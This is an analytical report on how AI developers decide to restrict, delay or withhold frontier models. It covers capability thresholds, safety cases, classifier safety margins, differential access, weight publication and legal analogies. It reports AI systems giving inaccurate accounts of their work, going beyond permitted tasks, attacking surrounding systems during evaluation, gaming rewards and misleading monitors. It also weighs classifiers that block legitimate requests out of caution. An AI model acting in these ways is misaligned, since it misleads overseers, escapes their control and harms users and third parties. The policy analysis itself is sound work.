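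All four models still reached customers. A precautionary classification changes which protections a model needs. The company must then show that those protections work, and the standard for showing this is often just as vague. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, without saying what refusal rate would have been too low.

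### Why Anthropic judged Mythos 5 below CB-2

By contrast, Anthropic judged in June 2026 that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Yet the system card that Mythos 5 shares with Claude Fable 5 states that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

The two statements are compatible. A model might help a well-funded group make a known weapon faster without helping it design a new one. It might also save experts time without giving them any ability they lacked. If CB-2 requires help with novel weapons, evidence that a model helps with other work does not establish that it has crossed that threshold.

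But that evidence makes it harder to show that the model falls below the threshold. Under the wording that applied to Opus 4, Anthropic would have had to determine that Mythos 5 was sufficiently far below the threshold, not just find no proof that it was above it. If a model already gives significant help to capable groups, one obvious reason to be confident that it is below the threshold no longer applies. The remaining argument depends on how much more capable the model would have to be to help with something new, which is mostly a matter of expert opinion.

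Testing is also less likely to settle the question than it was for Astra. OpenAI could run Astra's attacks and see whether they worked, but nobody can responsibly build a new pathogen to find out whether a model's design works, and evaluators have no model known to have that ability on which to check their tests. Anthropic may still be right, but "not crossed" rests on weaker evidence here than "crossed" did for Astra. Since a novel weapon could do far more damage than a known one, even a small remaining probability that the threshold has been crossed could justify the stricter protections.

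### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but announced on 28 September that it would not. Capability thresholds played no visible part in the decision. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in some tests the model gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking back.

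Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on communicating with users about its work. It did worse on both than GPT-6 Astra. The Wall Street Journal, quoted at length in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, reported that GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when doing so might be unsafe.

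OpenAI needed only to find that the model behaved worse than one already available, not to show that these habits would cause a catastrophe. Because customers already had the better-behaved model, they lost little from the decision. Altman called it part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. Both commercial and safety reasons supported the decision, so the case doesn't show what OpenAI would do with a badly behaved model that customers strongly wanted.

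A poor result on a behaviour test is easier to act on than a good one, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual but is unlikely to behave worse. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra included decoys, built after the Hugging Face incident, that tempted a model to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol pursued the decoys in 56% of these tests, and Astra in none. Astra's result is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence of good behaviour than Sol's is of bad behaviour.

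OpenAI hopes to reuse the base model behind GPT-6.1 Astra and train it further. If that training targets the tests that exposed the problem, passing them later will be weaker evidence that the problem is fixed, and evaluators will need new tests.

Tests can also miss a problem. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that failed during limited use by staff in ways that no existing evaluation had covered. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole sessions and then restored limited access. A company that accepted only scores as evidence would have had no basis for the decision to pause access, which came from observing the model in use.

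### Who recommends, who decides and who can override

OpenAI's 2025 framework divides authority three ways. The Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends a course of action. The chief executive, or someone they appoint, decides whether to release the model and accepts any remaining risk. The board can review and reverse that decision. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* also gives the board's Safety and Security Committee the authority to delay a release until the company has dealt with safety concerns.

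So the directors can stop a release if they hear of the problem in time, but the advisers can't. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it reaches the public. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review the resulting judgments, so it's unclear which ones it sees.

At the time of Opus 4, Anthropic's policy gave the decision jointly to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive in charge of carrying out the policy. If they decided to go ahead, they had to share the decision and the evidence before the release with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who help choose the directors. The policy did not require either body to agree.

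In both companies, the person responsible for commercial success also has the main say over risks. Formal powers help only if people are willing and able to use them. Gizmodo's *Yet Another Safety Leader at OpenAI Has Left* reports that in July 2026 Jain became interim head of safety systems, under a vice president, after her predecessor left. An interim manager may find it harder to oppose a release, but two months later Jain publicly defended holding back GPT-6.1 Astra.

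David Robinson, who helped draft OpenAI's framework and has since left the company, thinks culture matters more than specific rules. People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace* summarises his argument that a company rushing from one launch to the next can't take enough care. He wants developers to work more like nuclear plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection against human error. OpenAI replied that it pauses training and holds back models when it needs to slow down.

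### Anthropic's weaker commitment to pause

A developer gives up more by pausing than by taking any other precaution. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* traces safety frameworks back to a proposal METR made in 2023, and a conditional promise to stop was central to the early frameworks. Under Anthropic's policy, the company would stop training more capable models if it could not make them safe enough.

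Version 3 of the policy, from February 2026, loosened this promise. Semafor and Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause for lack of adequate safeguards if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. In exchange, the new policy commits the company to publishing its safety plans and regular reports on its models' risks.

Anthropic argued that a careful developer who stops alone may make the world less safe. Less careful competitors would then set the pace of development, and the developer that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that one company's promises made little sense while its competitors were racing ahead. This is another form of the earlier dispute about baselines, because Anthropic was now considering how much risk its own pause would remove,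 which may be very little if others continue.

Critics objected that the new condition removes the promise when competitors are close. The promise was meant for that situation, because that is when a company is most tempted to cut corners. Anthropic also judges for itself whether it has a lead. If every developer adopted the same condition, none would have to stop in a close race, even if all of them thought the danger was unacceptable. In the same Time article, Chris Painter of METR worried that without fixed triggers, the danger could rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

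The argument about competition is strong against an indefinite pause by one company but weaker against a short one. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models for 11 days in September 2026 and resumed on 1 October. Anthropic later delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks. According to InfoCom, it described that decision as independent of any safety incidents.

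These pauses show that companies can still stop without a binding promise. But when pauses are voluntary, competitors and the public cannot predict the next one. OpenAI complained of similar uncertainty about other developers, saying that its own pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it did not know whether they applied comparable standards.

### What a decision record should contain

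Disputes like these are hard to settle afterwards if nobody wrote down why the company acted. A useful record separates the test result from the conclusion people drew from it and names the person who made the decision. The table shows such a record for Astra's release, based on OpenAI's announcement of 1 September.

| Entry | What it should state | What OpenAI announced for Astra |
|---|---|---|
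| Result | what the tests showed, under which conditions | working attacks on a hardened browser and operating system, and two new flaws found during another test |
| Inference | the wider claim, and how sure its authors are | Astra can attack many well-protected systems without guidance; no level of confidence |
| Dissent | who disagreed, and on what grounds | none mentioned |
| Rule applied | the threshold, the standard of proof and who had to meet it | the two conditions for Critical, and safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" severe harm |
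| Decision-maker | a named person or body, and anyone who overruled a recommendation | "we" |
| Expiry | a date, or events that reopen the decision | none, though OpenAI planned to keep adjusting the safeguards |

OpenAI may record the missing entries internally. Some, such as the names of staff who objected, might be better kept from the public so that people feel free to object. The board still needs to see them. A director who reads only the final recommendation can't tell whether the advisers were unanimous or split four to three.

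An expiry date matters because even a sound decision can become outdated without anyone noticing. Better tools may bring out more of the model's ability, attackers may find a new jailbreak, or a competitor may release a similar model for free. The record for a precautionary classification should also state what evidence would justify lifting it. Otherwise a company could keep a harmless model restricted indefinitely, or quietly drop the restriction when it became inconvenient.

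### Safety cases

A decision record can be a page long, but the full argument behind it may need a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The developer starts with one main claim, such as "offering this model to vetted customers for six months will not cause unacceptable cyber harm", and breaks it into smaller claims that together would establish it: the vetting keeps out most attackers, the filters stop most of the rest, and staff can cut off anyone who gets through. Each smaller claim needs its own evidence. A reviewer can then challenge a particular claim, for example by showing that the filters fail against requests in another language.

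This puts the burden of proof on the developer, and it still works when tests can't show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Anthropic's *Safety Cases* begins with a hypothetical model whose developer can't rule out that it could cause a catastrophe, or that it could hide its abilities or undermine monitoring. The paper sketches three other arguments for safety, based on examining the model's internal workings, on controls that would hold even if the model resisted them, and on showing that training gave the model no incentive to sabotage.

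On 28 September 2026, the day it announced the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" for these documents and conceded that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover three areas:

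- **technical safeguards:** training for good behaviour, containment and monitoring, with limits on how often a model may recognise that it is being tested before training must stop;
- **operations:** recorded dissents, a statement of the remaining risk, the ability to pause or reverse a run, and approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist;
- **investigation:** finding the cause of each incident and disclosing it, using tamper-proof records of what the agents did.

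Asking staff to imagine how a training run might fail, and recording their objections before it starts, is an especially good idea. But The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only training, not internal use or public release. A company could therefore follow all of them and still have no written argument for releasing the model. thezvi considers the guidelines a large improvement on current practice but doubts that following them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. thezvi also wants approval from the board and ordinary technical staff as well as from a research manager, and would count a model's attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if the safeguards stopped it.

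Older industries have also learned that a developer can write a safety case to justify a decision it has already made. After a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and crashed in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, an official inquiry found that the people who wrote its safety case had assumed the aircraft was already safe and had missed the hazard that destroyed it.

Independent reviewers are the obvious protection when the evidence is uncertain. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to examine its models from inside the company and complement its safety cases. Apollo will assess four claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developers and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind any attempt to do so. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including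 evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi praises the choice of reviewers but argues that they have less access than Altman promised in September, when he pledged to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access.

By December, OpenAI was proposing that every developer prove its safeguards are adequate before any of its models passes a set capability threshold. The criteria for the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the model. InfoCom points out that the proposal leaves open how to enforce the thresholds and what role governments would play.

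## Choosing which restriction to impose, and when to change it

A company that decides a model is too risky to release without limits has to choose which limits to impose. The table lists nine options, roughly from lightest to heaviest. Classifiers are separate AI systems that read requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Weights are the numbers, fixed in training, that determine how a model responds. Anyone who has them can run the model.

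| Restriction | Finding it answers | What it leaves open | Cost to legitimate users | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | misuse or misbehaviour is possible but rare | harm done before anyone reacts | less privacy | yes |
| Refusals and classifiers | the model can help with an identifiable kind of harm | jailbreaks, and harmful tasks split into innocent-looking parts | some blocked requests | yes |
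| Fallback to a weaker model | only the new model's extra ability is dangerous | the same requests that the classifiers miss | a worse answer instead of none | yes |
| Vetted users | an ability is useful to defenders and attackers alike | stolen accounts and dishonest insiders | paperwork, and exclusion of people who can't pass | yes, except for what users have already learned |
| Limits by place or nationality | the threat comes mainly from certain countries | local attackers, and foreign ones who hide their location | exclusion regardless of conduct | yes |
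| Internal use only | safeguards against public misuse aren't ready | theft, misuse by staff and misbehaviour inside the company | no access | yes |
| Delay | evidence or safeguards are incomplete | risks from models already in use | a wait | yes, but nobody recovers the lost time |
| Withheld weights | the model is safe only behind the company's own protections | misuse through the online service | no private copies or independent modification | yes, while publication is not |
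| Withdrawal | a serious problem appears after release | downloaded copies and attacks already prepared | disruption to anything built on the model | yes, for a model on the company's servers |

The order is only rough because the same restriction affects some users more than others. Withholding weights doesn't affect someone who uses the model through a website, while a nationality limit blocks all access for the people it excludes.

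The restriction has to fit the risk that the evaluation found. If tests show that a model can help people write cyberattacks, vetting users works fairly well because it denies most attackers access to the model. Vetting helps much less if the model goes beyond its instructions in tests, as GPT-6.1 Astra did, because an honest customer's agent could still break into somebody else's system. Better containment, monitoring of the agent's actions and further training address that problem more directly.

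With fallback, the company passes only the requests that a classifier flags to an older model that the public can already use. An attacker then gains nothing new, and a legitimate user who triggers the classifier by mistake still gets an answer. The company should tell the user about the switch, because someone who asks for a security check of their software might otherwise believe that the strongest model had found no flaws.

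### Anthropic's safety margin

A defender and an attacker may type the same request, so any filter on cyber requests makes mistakes. In a post on Claude Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic sorts these requests into four categories:

- **Prohibited use:** writing ransomware, sabotaging power or water systems, or moving stolen data. The classifiers are meant to block all of it.
- **High-risk dual use:** writing working attacks, moving between machines on a network, or testing a system's defences by attacking it with the owner's permission. Security professionals do this every day, but Anthropic expects to block it until it can better limit access to people it trusts.
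- **Low-risk dual use:** scanning publicly accessible systems, or finding flaws that other models and tools can already find. Anthropic allows many of these requests and blocks a large fraction.
- **Benign use:** fixing known flaws, analysing logs, or taking malicious software apart to study it. Any blocks here are probably mistakes.

The safety margin consists of the benign and low-risk requests that the classifiers block out of caution. A request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

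Anthropic doesn't publish the error rates, so the figures here are invented. Suppose a model receives 100,000 cyber requests a week, of which 1,000 are harmful.

| Margin | Harmful requests missed | Legitimate requests blocked | Harmful share of all blocked requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 200 (20%) | 990 (1%) | 45% |
| Medium | 50 (5%) | 4,950 (5%) | 16% |
| Wide | 10 (1%) | 19,800 (20%) | 5% |

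Moving from the narrow margin to the medium one stops 150 more harmful requests and blocks 3,960 more legitimate ones, or about 26 for each additional harmful request stopped. Moving from the medium margin to the wide one stops only 40 more harmful requests and blocks another 14,850 legitimate ones, or about 371 for each. A company that considers a missed harmful request 100 times as bad as a blocked legitimate one should therefore choose the medium margin, while a company that considers it 500 times as bad should choose the wide one.

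That ratio is hard to settle because blocking a legitimate request can also cause harm. If a hospital's technician can't get help finding a flaw, an attacker may find it first.

Attackers can also reword a request and try again. If their attempts were independent, an attacker who made 20 would have a 64% chance of getting at least one past the medium margin and an 18% chance of getting one past the wide margin. This favours a wide margin, but monitoring may deal with the same problem with less disruption to other users, because a company that notices 20 blocked requests from one account can suspend it.

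### Different safeguards for different users

The best margin depends on who is sending the requests. Suppose the company vets its users, and only 10 of their 100,000 weekly requests are harmful. With the error rates in the table, the narrow margin would miss 2 of the harmful requests and block about 1,000 legitimate ones. The medium margin would stop 1.5 more harmful requests on average but block about 4,000 more legitimate ones, or roughly 2,700 for each additional harmful request stopped. Even a company that would choose the wide margin for the public should choose the narrow one for this group.

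Anthropic followed this reasoning when it launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. The two products share one underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5 is for the general public and has the enlarged safety margin. Mythos 5 has looser safeguards, and Anthropic offers it only to selected users. A capability evaluation of the underlying model applies to both products, but each needs its own safeguard evaluation. A jailbreak that defeated all of Fable 5's cyber protections would give the public much of the capability Anthropic reserves for Mythos 5 users.

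Anthropic also runs Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Mythos models so they can find and fix flaws in important software. OpenAI's Daybreak programme has a similar purpose. The generally available version of GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced cyber requests. When the model launched, OpenAI said it would use Daybreak to expand access and introduce less restrictive cyber safeguards.

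Both programmes are forms of differential access, which means arranging access to AI so that defenders benefit more than attackers. A developer can promote access to a low-risk ability, for example by publishing the model or paying for defenders to use it. It can manage access to a medium-risk ability by checking identities and controlling which functions each user gets. It can refuse access to the most dangerous abilities by default and make exceptions for a few defenders.

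The developer decides which defenders get access by considering how securely each could handle the model and how many other people depend on that defender. A large maker of network software may do well on both counts. A small hospital is also critical, but it may have no security staff, and an attacker might steal its account. The developer or a government can instead run the model on the hospital's behalf and give the hospital only the results.

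The case against shutting out all defenders is that attackers will eventually get similar tools, by stealing a model or waiting for an open-weight one. AISI found that open-weight models trail leading closed ones by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, which gives a rough idea of the head start defenders can expect. Having the model early helps only if defenders use that time to repair systems.

Restricting access by location or nationality is a cruder form of vetting because it treats an easily checked fact as a sign of intent. It excludes honest foreigners and doesn't stop local criminals. It makes more sense when the main threat is a particular state or when a government requires it, though resellers can still pass access on to people who are excluded.

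### Why downloadable weights need a stricter test

A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor it, improve its filters, and withdraw or restore access. Anthropic, for example, restored Fable 5 to users worldwide after a government suspension in June 2026. A company can't do any of this with a copy on someone else's computer. Whoever has the copy can remove the filters, train the model to stop refusing, and keep using it after the company has withdrawn the model.

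Underestimating a model's risk does more harm if attackers can download the weights, because the company can't then withdraw them. Suppose a company expects a model to add 4 successful attacks a year, but it actually adds 80. If the model runs only on the company's servers and staff discover the error after three months, they can withdraw it after about 20 attacks. If attackers have downloaded the weights, the 80 attacks a year continue until defenders adapt or the attackers switch to something better.

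An evaluation of downloadable weights also has to cover a longer period than one of an online model. An online model needs to be safe until the next review, which the company can bring forward if someone builds a better tool for the model. Downloadable weights have to remain safe for the model's useful life, whatever tools and extra training people devise in that time. Evaluators should test the weights without the company's filters and after a serious attempt to train away the refusals, and should leave a margin for later improvements.

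DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that became popular by letting people download its models, adopted part of this approach in a policy published in December 2026. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. DeepSeek will classify a model separately in each area, because a model that trails its rivals overall may still be unusually good at one dangerous task. IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* sets out the three levels:

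| Level | The model's ability in an area | Conditions for release |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | below the strongest open-weight model | DeepSeek may offer it online and publish the weights |
| L2 | equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the global frontier | red-line analysis, strict protections and explicit approval; for weights, also a test without guardrails and consideration of a staged release |
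| L3 | at or above the global frontier | red-line analysis; no published weights unless DeepSeek shows and documents a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and its red lines |

Red lines are the outcomes or levels of danger that DeepSeek won't accept. An internal ethics committee gives approval at L2, according to Inc. Russia. If DeepSeek can't show a margin at L3, it may delay the release, substitute another version or limit particular abilities.

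Permission to offer a model online doesn't include permission to publish its weights. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) explains that DeepSeek will test models it is considering releasing for download with its online service's protections switched off, since a downloaded copy may not include them. This makes the test much more relevant to the decision to publish weights than a test of DeepSeek's own chatbot would be.

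The levels are less reassuring because they depend on what other models can do. Whenever any company publishes a stronger open model, L1 covers more dangerous abilities. The levels therefore use the added-risk baseline and have the same problem of risk creep.

The margin at L3 is a better safeguard in principle because it puts the burden of proof on the people who want to publish, but it has no stated size. Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* quotes DeepSeek as saying that its red lines rest mainly on expert judgment and the emerging international discussion. DeepSeek also documents the margin internally, so outsiders may never see the argument for it. Actualno cites the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found published safety results for only 3.6% of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies.

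A developer can also try to weaken a dangerous ability before publishing the weights. Alibaba and Tencent have released models with reduced offensive cyber abilities, according to Actualno. Unlike a filter on the developer's server, this protection still applies when people run the model on their own computers. Evaluators still need to check whether further training restores the ability, and whether weakening it also made the model worse at cyber defence.

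Withholding a model's weights hurts businesses that run models on their own computers because they can't send confidential data to an outside service. It also limits independent researchers, who learn more from a model when they can inspect its weights. Inc. Russia points out that such businesses could switch to open models from Alibaba, Moonshot AI and others. If those models are equally dangerous and have weaker safeguards, DeepSeek's restriction would do little for safety.

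### The dispute over keeping models internal

Restricting a model to the company's own staff prevents public misuse, but the model itself remains dangerous. In November 2026, staff at two leading developers were arguing over this option. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources to report on the widening gap between what the systems can do and what people can control.

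Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarises two technical worries from the report. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to game its rewards and bypass guardrails. The most advanced internal models have also reportedly given deceptive explanations of their reasoning that satisfied human monitors. The sources are anonymous, and their accounts don't show how often this happened.

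Some staff thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff also debated whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes a middle course, in which companies offer limited access through business, scientific and mathematical products.

The case for keeping a model internal is that criminals can't ask it for help and the company can still release it later. The public may also benefit from the model's work. Unreleased models at both companies reportedly helped produce mathematical proofs, and a company can publish a proof without releasing the model.

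On the other side, an Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*. The July attack on Hugging Face supports this, since OpenAI's models carried it out during an evaluation, without any customer asking them to. An internal model can also speed up development of a more powerful successor, while few outsiders can study it.

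The spokesperson's point is sound, but it doesn't justify release. If a company can't control a model when only its own staff use it, giving it to millions of customers will probably add to the danger. The same evidence supports limiting internal use too, or not training the next model until control improves. Anthropic told Axios that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

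OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Its 2025 framework already covers internal models to some extent, because the safeguards it requires at the Critical level apply even to models OpenAI doesn't intend to release.

In August 2026, OpenAI strengthened its protections for training and internal testing. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that the new monitoring tracks a model's written reasoning and tool use. It also uses classifiers that examine the model's internal activity, and automated investigators. The internal signals could be important if models are learning to write misleading explanations, but OpenAI still needs to show that the classifiers detect deception that written reasoning conceals.

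If a model might misbehave, staff access to it needs its own limits. It also needs its own conditions for suspension, such as unexpected failures like those that led OpenAI to pause access to its long-running model.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but argues that developers need to slow down enough to proceed safely.

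Anthropic delayed training its latest AI model because it wanted time to protect its weights better and improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches human intentions. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei said the delay was not due to a specific security incident or concern, and Scripps News also describes it as a proactive step.

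Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models, for a different reason. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) treats the two decisions as one, but quotes Amodei's explanation that the company's misuse classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. Amodei also said Anthropic had limited internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its controls.

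The release pause responds to a finding about safeguards, so it can end once the classifiers improve and pass a test. No such finding prompted the training delay. Amodei said Anthropic would extend it if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January. Such a delay can prevent a problem that no test has yet revealed, but without stated criteria, outsiders cannot easily judge whether the company ended it too soon.

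With the extra time, Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety-related work and is moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It now requires its most sensitive models to run on computing clusters with tightly limited access. Smaller research projects continue.

Anthropic is also trying a 14-day wait after it finishes training any model that advances the frontier. During that time, staff may not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable, though they may use it for safety and security work once they consider it safe for internal use. The wait gives people time to study the model before using it to build its successor. Two weeks may be enough for a fixed set of tests, but some failures appear only over long periods of use.

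Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the training delay, because Anthropic set the original date and will decide when it is ready. Anthropic's share prospectus had already disclosed in October a delay of more than a month, and the company released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. The prospectus is some evidence that the delay was real, since false statements to investors carry legal risk, but it doesn't show how much safer the delay made the next model.

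Amodei considers six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. That is a plausible measure of commercial cost. To measure the safety benefit, Anthropic would need to publish what had changed by January, such as how much harder its weights had become to steal, and let the evaluators working inside the company check it.

### When to tighten or loosen a restriction

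When a company imposes a restriction, it should also decide what would lead it to change that restriction. One reason to reconsider is the arrival of better tools, which can bring out much more of a model's ability, as METR's tests of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max suggested. If such a tool becomes available for a model already in use, the company should retest the model with it and may need to limit the riskiest functions until the results arrive.

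An incident can justify tighter restrictions before anyone understands its cause. If an agent escapes its test environment, the company can suspend similar tests that day and then work out whether the fault lay in the model, the instructions or the network. But people can respond only to incidents they know about. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Google's Gemini model hacked into three companies in May, and that Google disclosed this in September, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal. Customers and other developers lost about four months in which they could have checked for similar behaviour.

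The response to a new jailbreak should depend on what it lets attackers do. Anthropic has drafted a scale with five levels, from informational to critical. The level depends on how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily attackers can find it. Staff can raise the level if they think it understates the danger, for example because there is no quick fix, but they can't lower it. This prevents a company from explaining away a high score, although staff who want a low one could still argue for it on each of the four factors.

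Better safeguards are the best reason to loosen a restriction. If an improved classifier in the earlier example missed 1% of harmful requests and blocked 5% of legitimate ones, the company could let through 14,850 more legitimate requests a week while keeping the protection of the wide margin. Better vetting could also let more security professionals use the high-risk functions that Fable 5 blocks. In both cases, the company should test the new safeguard, including against attacks its designers haven't seen, before relaxing the old one.

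A restriction can become less useful when rivals' models gain the capability it blocks, even if the safeguards haven't improved. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw then would have been serious if no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would add nothing today, because every scanner detects the flaw. Anthropic applies similar reasoning when it blocks Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find.

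A rival's model justifies looser access only if it offers attackers the same practical help. An equally capable model behind strong filters doesn't do that, but one with published weights might. The company should also check that defenders have had time to respond, since a flaw that every tool can find is still dangerous on unpatched computers.

A company should usually tighten restrictions faster than it loosens them. It can restrict a model for a few days on weak evidence and reverse the decision without much disruption, provided that the restriction expires unless someone renews it. Loosening works better in stages, starting with a small vetted group and then adding more users, with monitoring at each stage. Publishing the weights should come last, if at all, because the company can't undo it.

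## Why a technical finding is not a legal or policy verdict

People often describe a restriction as if a test had imposed it. A company announces that a model "failed" an evaluation, or an official says that testing "showed" a product to be unsafe, and nobody mentions the person who made the decision. There are three arguments for keeping the finding and the verdict apart:

1. A legal term such as "unreasonable risk" does not mean what a benchmark measures.
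2. Whether a risk is acceptable depends on values and on who bears the harm.
3. A verdict needs authority, reasons and a chance to contest it, and a test supplies none of these.

Courts faced the same problem with clinical evidence long before anyone tested a language model, and some of their mistakes are instructive.

### What "unreasonable risk" means

A benchmark measures how often a model succeeds at certain tasks, whereas a legal standard usually concerns the consequences for people and sometimes the burden of avoiding them.

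American chemicals law shows how much a regulatory decision can depend on the meaning of a legal term. The Toxic Substances Control Act lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restrict a chemical that presents an "unreasonable risk". The EPA banned most asbestos products in 1989, but an appeals court overturned most of the ban in 1991, largely because the agency had not properly weighed the costs or shown that a less burdensome measure would not be enough. In 2016 Congress told the EPA to judge whether a risk is unreasonable without considering cost. The agency banned chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos still in use in the country, in 2024. Scientists had known throughout that asbestos causes cancer, but whether cost was relevant was a legal question that a better measurement of toxicity could not have settled.

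If a law forbade AI releases that pose an unreasonable risk, a model's 60% score on hacking tasks wouldn't settle whether the benefits of release count, or whether a risk becomes reasonable because rivals already create it. Those are questions about the law, and more testing wouldn't answer them.

The American psychiatric manual, DSM-5 (2013), warns of a similar gap when diagnoses are used in court. It describes an "imperfect fit" between legal questions and the information in a diagnosis. For example, a diagnosis of schizophrenia does not usually establish that someone is unfit to stand trial, because people with the same diagnosis can differ widely in what they can do. The court also needs to know how the illness affects the relevant abilities, such as following the proceedings and helping a lawyer. DSM-5 still describes a diagnosis as useful to courts, provided that they don't treat it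 as the answer to the legal question.

A developer's classification of a model as High or Critical summarises evidence about the model, but it does not establish how risky a particular release would be.

Legislators can sometimes make a technical finding settle a legal question by writing the measurement into the law. In most American states, driving with a blood alcohol concentration of 0.08% or more is an offence in itself, so the prosecutor doesn't have to prove that the driver was impaired. But legislators had decades of crash data, a clearly defined quantity and instruments that laboratories can calibrate. No measure of hacking ability has all of these yet. Even with alcohol, a driver can challenge the result by showing that the device was faulty.

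### Hall v. Florida and Hamm v. Smith

In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the US Supreme Court barred the execution of people with intellectual disability, but it left states to decide how to identify them. Florida required an IQ score of 70 or less before a court would consider any other evidence of disability.

Freddie Lee Hall was on death row in Florida for a murder committed in 1978. According to *Intellectual Disability, IQ Measurement Error, and the Death Penalty*, he presented IQ scores of 73, 80 and 71 from three examiners. The judge found no score of 70 or less and upheld the death sentence, and Florida's highest court agreed.

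The judge had treated each score as exact. On common IQ tests the standard error is about 2.5 points, so psychologists read a score as a range of about five points either side. The range for Hall's score of 71 is 66 to 76, and the range for his 73 is 68 to 78, so both include the cutoff of 70. Only his score of 80, with a range of 75 to 85, is clearly above the cutoff.

In *Hall v. Florida*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2014) struck down Florida's rule by five votes to four. It held that a defendant whose score falls within the test's margin of error must be able to present further evidence, including evidence of difficulties in everyday life. Clinicians require both a low score and such difficulties for a diagnosis, so Florida had also treated one part of the diagnosis as the whole.

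The Court said that Hall "may or may not be" disabled, as quoted in the UNC School of Government's *Smith's Criminal Case Compendium*, but that he must have the chance to make his case. In engineering terms, it added a guard band of two standard errors in the defendant's favour, rather than simply moving the cut-off from 70 to 75. A score inside the band leads to a hearing instead of an automatic result.

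*Hall* strongly supports taking measurement error into account, but it offers weaker support for giving an AI developer a hearing before anyone restricts its model. Hall faced an irreversible punishment and had a constitutional right at stake. A company that has to wait a few months to release a product loses much less, and releasing the product may be the irreversible mistake.

The Supreme Court did not explain how to combine several IQ scores. It agreed to consider that question in the case of Joseph Clifton Smith, whom an Alabama court had sentenced to death for a 1997 killing. His scores ranged from 72 to 78, according to Alabama Political Reporter's *Supreme Court rejects Alabama death penalty IQ case* (2026).

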